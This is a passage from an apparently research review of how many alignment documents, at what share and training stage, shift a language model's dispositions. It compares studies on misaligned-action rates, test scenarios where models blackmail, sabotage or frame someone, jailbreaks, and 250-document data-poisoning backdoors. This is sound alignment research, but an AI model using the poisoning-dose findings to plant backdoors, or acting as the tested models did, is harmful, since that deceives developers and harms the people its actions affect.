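Two comparisons in this experiment bear on count and share. The first compares a run with documents throughout training to a run with documents only in midtraining. In both runs, the documents made up about 1% of the data in each stage that included them, but the first run had many more documents in total, and its effect was more durable. If only the share within a stage mattered, the two runs should have ended up closer together. However, the first run also had documents in an extra stage, so either timing or count could explain the difference.

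The second comparison holds the count fixed. The midtraining and continued-pretraining runs used the same 500 million synthetic tokens, which made up 1% of the midtraining data and 50% of the continued-pretraining data. Continued pretraining had the larger effect, both before and after post-training. The higher share may explain this, but the runs also differed in other ways. Midtraining lasted about 11,900 gradient steps and continued pretraining about 240. Continued pretraining also came after midtraining had finished, and it raised the learning rate from zero back to three quarters of its pretraining peak. Documents that a model sees last and at a high learning rate could have a large effect whatever their share.

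The frequency-matching formula shows how much the documents' placement in training mattered. For the formula to match the observed base-model rates, documents spread throughout training would have to compete with about 1.4 billion tokens of relevant clean text, and documents added in continued pretraining with only about 10 million, even though the two models trained on almost the same clean corpus.

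Documents about AI systems behaving badly had opposite effects on the post-trained model when both their dose and timing changed. With 500 million tokens of them placed late in training, the model chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after post-training, above the baseline's 35%. With eleven times as many, 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout training, the rate was 51% before post-training and 27% after it.

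Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But in the model with misaligned documents throughout training, misalignment had already fallen substantially before post-training, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the documents' share of the data was unchanged and their count was still rising. The team found no explanation for this.

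### The same reflections, early or late

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, isolated the effect of timing better by giving two models the same inserted text at different points. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, about eight times the compute-efficient amount. A language model read 51.4 million of the training documents and wrote a first-person reflection on each, guided by a constitution (a written list of values). The reflections averaged 53 tokens each and totaled 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the data.

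One model trained on the reflections from the start, with each placed inside the document it discussed. Another trained on the documents without reflections until midtraining, when the team reintroduced the documents with the reflections added. At that stage, the team computed the loss only on the reflections, because the model had already trained on the documents. By the end, both models had trained on the same tokens, counting only those that contributed to the loss. Their post-training was also identical.

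The two models ended up with different values. On moral dilemmas that involve AI risks such as deception, the model with early reflections chose the aligned action 19 percentage points more often than the model with late reflections. It also scored 14 points higher on a hard set of questions about following the constitution. Truthfulness and justice ranked highest among the values implied by its choices. For the model with late reflections, learning and creativity ranked highest, as they did for models with no reflections, and it did no better than those models on the dilemmas.

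The late reflections worked at least as well as the early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The best timing therefore depended on which behaviour the researchers measured.

The count and the share of the whole run were identical, so neither is enough to predict the outcome. Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about memorisation when they confined the same insertions to different parts of a run, although in their experiment the late insertions led to more memorisation.

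Timing may not fully explain the difference between the early and late models. The early model learned each reflection together with the surrounding document, while the late model learned only the reflection, with the document as context. In a smaller experiment with early reflections, Minder and colleagues removed the loss on harmful documents and kept it on the reflections. The resulting model's performance on constitution questions was close to that of a model trained without reflections. Learning the document and its reflection together may therefore matter apart from timing. The smaller experiment doesn't settle this, because its model never learned to predict the harmful documents, whereas the late model had done so earlier in training.

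Tice and colleagues got strong results from late documents. In the midtraining runs, though, both studies found that midtraining alone was worse than starting early, when measured after post-training. The conflict is with Tice and colleagues' continued-pretraining run, in which half of every batch consisted of alignment documents. Minder and colleagues had no equivalent run.

The two studies also differ in their training content and tests. The documents in the first study described AI systems making nearly the same choices as those in the test. In the second, the reflections commented on ordinary web pages, and the test dilemmas were new to the model. Late training may be enough to teach a model how an AI assistant acts in a described situation, while changing its broader priorities may require more varied contexts. That would reconcile the two results, but nobody has run both kinds of data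 through the same training schedule.

The effect of the early reflections also depended on post-training. Minder and colleagues wrote their post-training conversations in the same reflective style. When they used the original answers from the source datasets instead, most of the advantage on the dilemmas was missing. Someone who tested only the original answers might have concluded that 2.7 billion tokens was too small a dose.

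### Doses from 250 documents upwards

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested much smaller doses. In their invented setting, an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews. One set of documents describes dispatchers who follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year. Another set describes dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew.

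Each model was trained on one set of documents, then instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned on 8,192 ambiguous examples in which the charter and the price pointed to the same crew. The test used cases where the two conflicted. The resulting preference needs no trigger phrase, so it counts as a disposition here, though a very narrow one.

The table shows how often models followed the charter in these cases. The first number in each cell is for a model trained on charter documents, and the second is for a control trained on ordinary text. Each document appeared four times, and the token figures include the repetitions.

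| Document tokens | Different documents | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion | 110 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 250 | 11% / 12% | 18% / 21% | not run | not run |
| 5 million | about 1,250 | 11% / 10% | 39% / 29% | 48% / 40% | not run |
| 19 million | about 4,800 | not run | 49% / 18% | 46% / 32% | 84% / 53% |
| 50 million | about 12,500 | 12% / 9% | 65% / 22% | 62% / 26% | not run |
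| 190 million | about 47,600 | not run | not run | 75% / 43% | 90% / 37% |
| 1 billion | about 180,000 | not run | not run | not run | 89% / no control |

(The 110-billion-parameter model in the 19-million row actually had 20 million tokens and an earlier version of the training recipe.)

Replay was half of the midtraining data at every dose, so the documents' share of the stage was always 50%. Yet in the 12-billion-parameter model, the gap over the control grew from nothing to 43 percentage points, so the share within a stage does not determine the effect by itself. But the number of gradient steps and the documents' share of everything the model had trained on both grew with the number of documents, so the sweep shows that a larger dose works better but does not give a value for α.

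The results are also noisy. Among the 27-billion-parameter controls, which had trained on no charter documents, the rate ranged from 26% to 43%. A ten-point difference between a model and its control could easily be due to chance, so the effect at 5 million tokens is uncertain.

In the first row, 250 documents had no effect on a 12-billion-parameter model, although the backdoor experiments succeeded with the same number. The failure may be due more to the small number of gradient steps than to the number of documents. A batch held 262,144 tokens, so a dose of 1 million document tokens with an equal amount of replay lasted only about eight steps, whereas 250 documents in the gibberish experiment could influence up to 250 separate steps. The charter models also had to go through instruction tuning before the test.

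One puzzling result is that the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, did not respond to the documents at any dose up to 50 million tokens. It could learn the charter's rules, since fine-tuning directly on charter-following examples brought it to about 95%, but it failed to apply a motive from the documents to ambiguous examples.

Baines and colleagues describe this model's behaviour as unaffected by midtraining, but their full results contain one exception. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter, the model with 50 million tokens of charter documents followed it 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the control. This result comes from a single run, but if it holds up, the documents had an effect that the ambiguous examples were too weak to reveal. The "required count" of documents for a small model would then depend on how researchers test for the effect.

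### One dose for several model sizes

In a second experiment, Baines and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same dose. They wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language with peculiar rules, and trained models of 12, 31 and 110 billion parameters on 40 million tokens of them. They later fine-tuned the models on demonstrations of four of the rules and left out the other four. Before that fine-tuning, the models used the four left-out rules at average rates of 39%, 49% and 41%, with no steady trend by size.

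With doses roughly proportional to model size, at 22, 56 and 200 million tokens, the rates were 48%, 60% and 75%. The extra documents evidently helped the largest model, and they also made its habits more durable. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples that demonstrated only some of the rules, it still used the omitted ones 50% of the time, compared with 11% for the same model with a dose of 40 million tokens.

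These figures don't show that the required count grows with model size. The 110-billion-parameter model comes from a different family with different pretraining, and the smallest model used the omitted rules more often after 22 million tokens (48%) than after 40 million (39%). A coding convention tied to the name "Python 4" is also closer to a cued skill than to a general disposition.

### A few thousand documents about animals

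The smallest dose with a large immediate effect comes from Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. To make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more compassionate towards animals, they trained it on about 2,500 documents that linked helpful AI assistants with concern for animal welfare. Many of the documents were written in the style of institutional reports. For comparison, they trained another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

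On 26 questions about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%. The two training sets had a similar number of examples, but the documents provided 5.12 million tokens of training signal, about 27 times as many as the answers, which provided about 190,000. The gap in scores may reflect this difference as much as the format. The experiment didn't vary the number of documents or the amount of clean data, so it shows only that a few thousand documents can visibly shift a disposition when they come last in training.

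A separate comparison supports one earlier conjecture about cues. With 5,400 documents per model in both conditions, documents that attributed compassion to AI assistants had a larger effect than documents about animal welfare that never mentioned AI. The cue therefore increased the effect per document.

### Content at a fixed dose

Other experiments also found that different kinds of documents had very different effects at similar doses. Baines and colleagues replaced all the documents that worked through an example of the charter's rules with documents that only described the rules in general terms. At the same dose of 50 million tokens, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter 37% of the time, down from 65%. The control followed it 22% of the time.

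One of Tice and colleagues' midtraining mixes contained 881 million tokens of uplifting fiction, made by rewriting public-domain stories to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. It lowered misalignment much less than 500 million tokens of the scenario documents did. The fiction consisted of only 5,219 very long texts, so it was the larger dose in tokens but by far the smaller one in documents. A simple explanation for its weaker effect is that most of a novel concerns other things, while the scenario documents closely resembled the test. The result could also be taken, less simply, as evidence that documents are the better unit.

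Even the choice of language model used to write the documents can matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used the same templates with three different models and got scores of 47%, 38% and 37%, although some of these comparisons rest on single training runs. By comparison, increasing the dose from 5 to 19 million tokens raised charter-following in the 12-billion-parameter dispatcher by ten points.

### How 164 examples overrode a motive

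Baines and colleagues trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of charter documents, and it followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the final fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples replaced by opposing examples that favoured the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%.

The paper gives three figures for the size of this opposing dose: 45,000 tokens, 80,000 and, in an appendix that covers several model sizes, 180,000. Examples ranged from 300 to 1,200 tokens, so 164 of them would contain between about 50,000 and 200,000. But the loss covered only the assistant's reply, which was about 2% of each example, so the training signal was about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, repeated twice. The count of 164 examples is the safest figure to use.

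The experiment can't show whether the effect came from the count of 164 examples or their 2% share, because the total was always 8,192. There is good reason to suspect the count, though. The other 8,028 examples were ambiguous, so they contained no evidence against choosing the cheapest crew, and adding more of them should do little to weaken the effect of the 164. An easy test would be to keep the 164 examples and increase the number of ambiguous ones tenfold. If the added examples favoured the charter instead, the ratio should matter.

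The charter documents did conflict with the 164 examples and far outnumbered them, but they came earlier in training. As in the reversals of emergent misalignment, a small amount of later data outweighed them. Increasing the charter documents from 190 million to 1 billion tokens only raised the rate at which the model followed the charter after the same 164 examples from 13% to 17%.

The effect was weaker in the other direction. A model trained on documents about the cheapest crew chose that crew 92% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning, and 46% of the time when 164 examples favoured the charter. The control chose the cheapest crew 9% of the time after the same examples, so the documents still had a substantial effect. The researchers' general claim that a tiny fraction of conflicting data "erases" the effect of midtraining is therefore too strong for this case.

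They also found partial resistance in a more realistic setting. They reproduced model spec midtraining, from Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), which trains a model on documents explaining the values a developer wants before fine-tuning it on examples of those values. The fine-tuning data had about 10,000 examples, and the test measured harmful actions by the model working as an agent. With the documents, replacing 2% of the good examples with bad ones raised the rate of misaligned behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the same replacement gave a rate of 65%.

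In that experiment, the other 98% of the examples did oppose the bad ones. If the model had simply matched the frequency of bad examples, the rise would have been about two percentage points, not 25. A second model, Qwen3-32B, was less sensitive, and its misalignment rate returned to the level of the original instruction-tuned model only when 80% of the examples were bad. The balance between good and bad examples matters, but the number of good examples needed to offset a bad one varies greatly between models.

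### What survives later training

A dose can look sufficient right after training and then lose its effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh followed their animal-welfare training with ordinary instruction tuning on unrelated subjects. After 2,500 examples, the document-trained model had fallen from 77% to 48%, and the comparison model scored 42%. After 5,000, they scored 52% and almost 52%. The gap closed partly because the comparison model improved, but the document-trained model also lost 29 points within the first 2,500 examples.

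Tice and colleagues found much better persistence. The documents in their continued-pretraining run had only an eighth as many tokens as the supervised fine-tuning that followed, yet most of the improvement remained. The team then trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, and misalignment rates changed little.

One obvious difference is the number of documents, 680,000 against about 2,500. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also point out that they trained a model that had already been instruction-tuned, whereas Tice and colleagues started from a base model. Training an assistant on documents may disturb its habits only temporarily, and further instruction tuning may restore them. An experiment that tested both doses from both starting points could show which difference matters more.

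Tice and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning, which may be a harder test. OpenAI researchers studied it in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak, Raymond and colleagues, 2026). According to Baines and colleagues' summary, the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during post-training for reasoning, and midtraining brought no clear improvement on more realistic chat and agent tests. The same review cites an Anthropic study, *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which the effects of documents about a constitution could persist through reinforcement learning. The outcome therefore differs between training recipes, and no published dose-response curve shows whether the number of documents accounts for the difference.

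Baines and colleagues got a weak result from reinforcement learning in their own setting. They added the charter training to a 26-billion-parameter model and rewarded it for correct answers to ambiguous cases. When the model answered without reasoning first, it followed the charter only about eight percentage points more often than the control. When it reasoned first, it often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting the charter documents word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

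The model therefore still had the information, but it no longer determined the choice. The same was true of the model trained on 164 conflicting examples. In conversation, its answers showed knowledge of the charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as those of the model trained without those examples. A dose-response curve based on a model's statements about its values could therefore look flat even as its behavior reverses.

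Early reflections did not give complete protection in Minder and colleagues' experiments either. After post-training, the researchers trained the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. This weakened the values of all the models, though those with early reflections kept their lead. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the earlier post-training restored most of what every model had lost.

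## Budgeting alignment data for a larger corpus

Nobody has measured α for a disposition, but a developer moving to a larger corpus still has to choose a dose. In their main run, Tice and colleagues mixed 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents into 500 billion tokens of pretraining text. Suppose a developer wants the same effect from 15 trillion tokens, about what the largest K2-Horizon model had in pretraining. That corpus is 30 times as large, so the dose has to grow by a factor of 30^α:

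| α | Inserted tokens | Documents | Share of 15 trillion | Writing cost, small model | Writing cost, frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant count) | 5 billion | 6.8 million | 0.03% | $2,500 | $200,000 |
| 0.25 | 12 billion | 16 million | 0.08% | $5,900 | $470,000 |
| 0.5 | 27 billion | 37 million | 0.18% | $13,700 | $1.1 million |
| 0.75 | 64 billion | 87 million | 0.43% | $32,000 | $2.6 million |
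| 1 (constant share) | 150 billion | 203 million | 1% | $75,000 | $6 million |

The document counts are based on 740 tokens per document, as in the original experiment. A developer who picks the middle row will insert 5.5 times as much data as needed if α is really 0, and only 18% of what is needed if α is 1. The calculation also does not account for model size, although a 15-trillion-token corpus would normally be used to train a larger model, which may learn more from each document.

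Midtraining needs a separate budget. Tice and colleagues included 500 million synthetic tokens in 50 billion tokens of midtraining. K2-Horizon's midtraining was 38 times as long, so the equivalent dose would be 500 million tokens at α = 0, about 3 billion at α = 0.5 and 19 billion at α = 1.

The starting dose matters as much as the exponent. Tice and colleagues did not look for the smallest dose that works, and their late runs did well with a tenth as many tokens. If a tenth is enough, the amount in every row of the table falls tenfold, which is the same reduction as if α were 0.32 instead of 1.

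### What the tokens cost

The small-model column uses $0.50 per million output tokens, the price on Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* product page. Willison (2026) recorded that price on 7 October 2026 in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*. OpenAI had set the same price for GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, according to Franzen (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*. The frontier column uses $40, which Willison (2026) gives for both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The small-model price is the closer match to the work of Tice and colleagues, who wrote their documents with small and mid-sized models such as GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

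Anthropic halves its price for batch jobs, but the bill could still be higher than the table suggests, because the table only counts text that ends up in the corpus. Haiku 5.5 always reasons before it answers, and the developer pays for the reasoning too. Long prompts also raise the cost. If the model reads 10,000 tokens of instructions before writing a 740-token document, the reading costs $0.001 and the writing costs $0.00037. Prompt caching, which discounts text repeated across prompts, can cut the reading cost by up to 90%.

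A developer could also write 5 billion tokens once and train on them 30 times, which gives a dose of 150 billion tokens for $2,500. Clarke and colleagues found that ten passes worked nearly as well as fresh examples for a triggered switch to German, but nobody has tried thirty passes for a disposition.

Training on the documents takes far more computing than the cost of writing them would suggest. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. Computing grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 1,800 GPU-hours for an extra 5 billion tokens and 55,000 for an extra 150 billion. The developer can avoid this extra computing by replacing some web text with the documents, but the model then trains on less web text.

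At small-model prices, the cost of writing the documents is a weak reason to prefer a constant count. Better reasons are that the documents displace other text and can reduce capability, and that 203 million of them would be hard to keep varied. Tice and colleagues had an average of 2,815 aligned documents for each of their 2,671 scenarios. With 150 billion tokens of aligned documents, each scenario would get about 76,000, unless the developer created 80,000 scenarios.

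### Why an attacker's minimum is a poor guide

The 250 documents that implanted the gibberish backdoor totaled 420,000 tokens, about 1/12,000 of the 5 billion in the table's first row. The poisoning experiments can't show whether developers are using far too much alignment data, because the attacker's task is much easier than theirs.

An attacker only has to teach a model one response to one trigger that never appears in clean text, and every inserted document can teach that same association. A developer who wants an honest model can't choose the situations in which honesty will matter. Those situations have no phrase in common, and clean text contains many examples of people and machines behaving dishonestly in them.

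*Teaching Claude Why*, an Anthropic paper by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), gives an example of a misleading narrow test. Its main tests put a model in a fictional scenario where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios built like these, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations unlike the training scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways too, but anyone who had used the blackmail test to decide how much of this data Sonnet 4.5 needed would have stopped too early.

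Alignment data also has to work more reliably than a backdoor. A backdoor is a serious security problem even if it works only half the time, but a developer needs the model to behave well far more often than that. Even in Tice and colleagues' main run, the model chose the misaligned action 13% of the time after post-training.

An attacker also doesn't need to insert enough text to affect the model's general capability, whereas a 1% dose of alignment documents came with a drop of about four points on standard benchmarks.

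A developer has some advantages over an attacker, who has to keep the dose small to escape notice and can't control what happens after the documents go in. The developer can place documents late in training, filter out text that opposes them, and write post-training data that agrees with them. Kutasov and colleagues compared a small Claude model trained on documents about Claude's constitution with one that was not, and the first model kept its advantage through reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness. Long training on coding or mathematics, where nothing rewards good character, would be a harder test.

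With these advantages, a developer who only wants to change one narrow habit might need no more data than an attacker. The 164 examples introduced late in training were enough to reverse the dispatcher's choices. A developer needs a large data budget when the change has to cover a broad range of behavior.

### Better documents in place of more documents

Kutasov and colleagues also compared the amount of training data with its content, by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations. The last column is the average rate of misaligned actions over the three kinds of scenario:

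| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, where the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with better reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the better answers | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers got the better answers by telling the model to think carefully about its role and be open about its uncertainty, then deleted those instructions before training. The assistant resists baiting in both versions, but it explains why only in the better one. Because some datasets differed slightly in size, the researchers repeated part of the comparison with exactly 8,000 conversations in each and got similar results.

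Better answers cut the rate fivefold with no extra tokens. Nearly tripling the tokens then cut it about threefold more, so volume still helped.

More surprisingly, 3 million tokens of advice conversations did as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, even though the user has the dilemma in these conversations and the assistant only gives advice, which looks much less like the test. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude reread each answer next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrite it. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Leaving out a similar step for the users' questions made no clear difference (the rate was 2%).

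This saving lowers the reference count, n₀, but can't be used to estimate α, because the comparison did not include the amount of clean data. Claude Sonnet 4 was also trained on the conversations after all its earlier training, so the 28-fold saving may not apply to documents scattered through pretraining.

Documents about the constitution kept helping at larger doses. When the researchers trained a base model on them and then on ordinary conversations, the blackmail rate kept falling as the set grew to 350 million tokens, the largest they tried. One mix of more than 300 million tokens reduced the rate from over 60% to 25%. In another experiment, they added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) about AI characters who handle difficult situations calmly and kindly. Misalignment fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. For at least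 some of the smaller doses, the researchers used slightly different kinds of documents instead of random samples from the largest set, so the results don't isolate the effect of volume, but they don't suggest that a few million tokens would have been enough.

Explanations may also save on later demonstrations, since model spec midtraining made a model less sensitive to bad fine-tuning examples.

In the budget table, higher-quality documents from a frontier model cost 80 times as much as documents from a small model. If writing were the only expense, the frontier documents would have to cut the required volume 80-fold to break even. They could be worth buying with a much smaller reduction, because the developer would also have fewer tokens to train on and make room for. Having a small model draft and then rewrite the documents might be cheaper still. Claude Sonnet 4, which is now an old model,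 did the rewriting in the advice experiment.

### Fewer items and shorter restatements

Gu and colleagues suggest two remedies for data that makes up too small a share of the corpus to have any effect. Both make each fact come up more often, to lift it over the threshold in their theory. If S facts divide a share r equally, each comes up with a frequency proportional to r/S. The smallest workable share is then

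r ∝ S / M^(b+1)

with M (the model's capacity) and b as before. Halving the number of facts halves the share that the model needs in order to learn them.

The obvious remedy is therefore to throw some of the items away. Gu and colleagues trained 410-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens, of which biographies of invented people made up 20%. They kept that share fixed and varied how many of 1.28 million people it covered:

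| People kept | Times each biography appeared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 50 | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | about 80 | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | about 89 | 39.8% |
| 50% | about 100 | 37.5% |
| 25% | about 200 | 23.5% |

Accuracy in the top row is no better than guessing. The accuracy figures appear to be out of all 1.28 million people. If so, the model in the bottom row was right about nearly everyone it had trained on and could not have scored much higher. The best result came from keeping just over half. Keeping slightly more brought accuracy back to almost nothing, so it is risky for a developer to aim for the optimum.

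Raising the share instead did not work. At 30%, with everyone included, accuracy was still 0.45%, and the average score on five standard benchmarks was 2.1 points lower than for a model trained on web text alone. The successful runs in the table lost 0.9 to 1.1 points.

The other remedy is to add compact restatements. For this, Gu and colleagues used real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each. They continued the pretraining of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, with this data at a 10% share. They then added one-line entries containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation, and kept the total share at 10%. An entry is so short that a small number of tokens goes a long way. Entries amounting to 10% of the original dataset's tokens roughly doubled how often each fact came up, and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, the facts came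 up three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. The benchmark scores were hardly any lower than without the entries. (Discarding half the people also quadrupled the number of facts learned from this dataset.)

Nobody has tried either remedy on a disposition. Discarding items might work better for dispositions than for biographies. A model can't infer the birthday of someone left out of the data from other people's birthdays, but Tice and colleagues found that behaviour improved almost as much in scenarios without any documents as in those with them. A developer with a small share of the corpus might therefore cover half as many scenarios with twice as many documents each. The danger is losing variety. Kutasov and colleagues improved behaviour on the blackmail-type tests by adding unused tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to their reinforcement-learning tasks,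 without changing the users' requests.

Compact restatements look less promising by themselves, since general descriptions of the dispatcher's charter were less effective than worked examples. But Gu and colleagues added their short entries to the full biographies rather than replacing them. Combining one-line statements of a principle with longer documents that apply it would be easy to test.

### Training-set size across 1,449 methods

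A large collection of fine-tuning experiments also suggests that data volume often doesn't limit alignment training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent and test ways to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Each attempt had about half an hour on one chip. Its score combined the improvements on three to five benchmarks, as a fraction of the distance to a perfect result.

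The agents produced 1,601 methods, and the researchers could extract a training-set size from the write-ups of 1,449. For seven of the ten faults, size and score were practically unrelated, with rank correlations between −0.12 and 0.11 (1 would mean that a larger set always went with a better score). The correlation for hallucination was 0.66, but its best methods used only 4% more examples than its worst. The correlation for reward hacking was 0.44, based on just 34 methods.

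Power seeking was the clear exception. The average number of examples rose steadily from 286 in the lowest-scoring tenth of methods to 530 in the highest-scoring tenth, with a correlation of 0.64. Since power seeking is one of the dispositions that alignment documents are meant to change, it would be unwise to generalize from the other seven faults.

Chen and colleagues caution that the sizes come from the agents' own descriptions and may not match what the code loaded. The comparison is also observational. The better methods differed from the worse ones in training objective, filtering and settings, so the result does not show that adding data to a given method would be useless.

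There are other reasons for caution. The agents could read and extend each other's code, and the methods for any one fault tended to use similar amounts of data, which leaves little variation to learn from. If the agents were good at choosing a suitable dataset size for each method, size and score would be unrelated even if the amount of data mattered a great deal. The fine-tuning also used only a few hundred to a few thousand examples, with no large corpus to dilute them.

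A more controlled comparison, on sycophancy alone, suggests that the training objective matters. When the agents could use any data but only ordinary supervised fine-tuning, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap to a perfect score. When they could also train the model to stay close to the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, the figure rose to 18.7%. With no restrictions, it was 26.4%. Each condition was a single search, but the differences are large. A developer using a weak objective may therefore gain more from improving it than from adding examples.

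Chen and colleagues also tried a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 by changing only the training data. The best of the more than 50 datasets it tested had about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. The open Tülu 3 pipeline, in contrast, used about 300,000 preference pairs. But the search chose the winning dataset from many using the same audit it was optimising for, so the score makes the dataset look better than it is. The early version had also already had some alignment training, so the 2,400 examples are better treated as an addition to that training than as a full alignment budget.

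### Setting the budget

A developer should record the dose as the number of documents, the number of tokens, the training stage and the share of that stage's tokens. For the main run of Tice and colleagues, this would be 6.8 million documents of about 740 tokens each, or 5 billion tokens, making up 1% of a 500-billion-token pretraining stage, plus another 500 million tokens making up 1% of midtraining. The record should also include the number of repetitions, the learning rate and the amount of clean text that follows. Anyone with a different corpus can then work out the dose as either a document count or a corpus fraction.

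It makes sense to decide what the documents should contain before deciding how many are needed. Comparing different kinds of documents by fine-tuning takes a few million tokens of each kind, and switching to better documents later would change the number required.

The next step is to budget for a range of α. For a disposition, α could still be as low as 0 or as high as 1, so the range in the example is 5 to 150 billion tokens. A mid-range dose is risky because, if dispositions have thresholds like the one for biographies, a dose that is somewhat too small could have no effect. One way to hedge is to start pretraining with a mid-range dose, test the model along the way, and hold back enough documents for a larger dose in midtraining or continued pretraining, where late placement can make up for some of the shortfall.

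Before buying most of those documents, the developer should measure α. A design that needs fairly little compute starts from one pretrained checkpoint and runs midtraining at two lengths, say 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, with the same three document counts at each length. All runs should use the same batch size and mix of clean data, so that only changes to the corpus affect the density of documents in a batch. At the rate Tice and colleagues report, the six runs would take about 12,000 H100 hours for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, or 36,000 with three random seeds. By comparison, training a 70-billion-parameter model on the 145 billion tokens between the two ends of the budget would take about 53,000 H100 hours.

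Because the lengths differ tenfold, α is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two required counts. If 100,000 documents bring misalignment down to 20% in the short run and the long run needs 300,000, α is about 0.48. Three doses are enough for a first estimate because a disposition shifts gradually, so the developer can interpolate between doses. Interpolation is harder with a backdoor that either works or doesn't. The result applies to midtraining and to that model size. The developer should also repeat the test after post-training, because a dose that is enough for the base model may not be enough for the assistant.

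## Predicting large training runs from small experiments

Nobody can afford to search for the right dose with full-size training runs, so forecasts have to come from small ones. A forecast depends heavily on what the experimenter keeps constant as the runs grow. Suppose α is 0.5, so that the required count rises from 1,000 documents at 10 billion tokens to 10,000 at 1 trillion. Two teams start with 2,000 documents in the small corpus, which is twice the requirement. As they scale up, one keeps the count constant and the other keeps the share constant:

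| Kept constant | Documents at 10 billion tokens | Documents at 1 trillion tokens | Dose relative to the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 2,000 | 2,000 | falls from 2 times to 0.2 times |
| Share | 2,000 | 200,000 | rises from 2 times to 20 times |

The team that keeps the document count constant will report that the effect disappears in large runs, while the team that keeps the corpus fraction constant will report that it gets stronger. Neither team has made a mistake, and the same contradiction arises for any α between 0 and 1.

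### How tightly the poisoning experiments bound α

In the from-scratch runs of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents failed and 250 succeeded at every model size. The steepest rise this allows is from just over 100 documents for the smallest corpus to 250 for the largest. The compute-efficient corpora ranged from 12 to 260 billion tokens, so

α ≤ ln(250/100) / ln(260/12) = 0.92 / 3.08 ≈ 0.30

The same calculation works for other comparisons in the study. The last column shows how much the requirement could rise if the data grew another hundredfold at the largest α allowed:

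| Comparison | Growth in training data | Threshold | Largest α | Possible rise over another 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million to 13 billion parameters, compute-efficient corpora | 22-fold | 100 to 250 | 0.30 | 3.9 times |
| The same, with the smallest model's half-length run included | 43-fold | 100 to 250 | 0.24 | 3.1 times |
| Model size fixed | 4-fold | 100 to 250 | 0.66 | 21 times |
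| GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuned to switch to German | 100-fold | 50 to 90 | 0.13 | 1.8 times |

At 26 trillion tokens, the requirement would be about 1,000 documents if α were 0.30, compared with 250 if the count stayed constant and 25,000 if the share did. An α of −0.30, which would mean the requirement falls as the corpus grows, would fit the top row equally well.

The bounds in the top two rows are less useful than they look, because model size changed along with the corpus. If α equals γ, the exponent for model size, the required count depends only on the number of tokens per parameter, which was 10, 20 or 40 in every run. With both exponents at 0.6, the thresholds at those ratios could have been 105, 159 and 241 documents without changing any run's result. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has 1,875 tokens per parameter and would need about 2,400 documents.

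The learning curves make an α that high unlikely. In a run with 500 documents, the model has trained on 500f documents and fD tokens by the time it has completed a fraction f of the run. If gibberish emerges as soon as the documents so far are enough for the tokens so far, then at a fixed model size

f ∝ D^(α/(1 − α))

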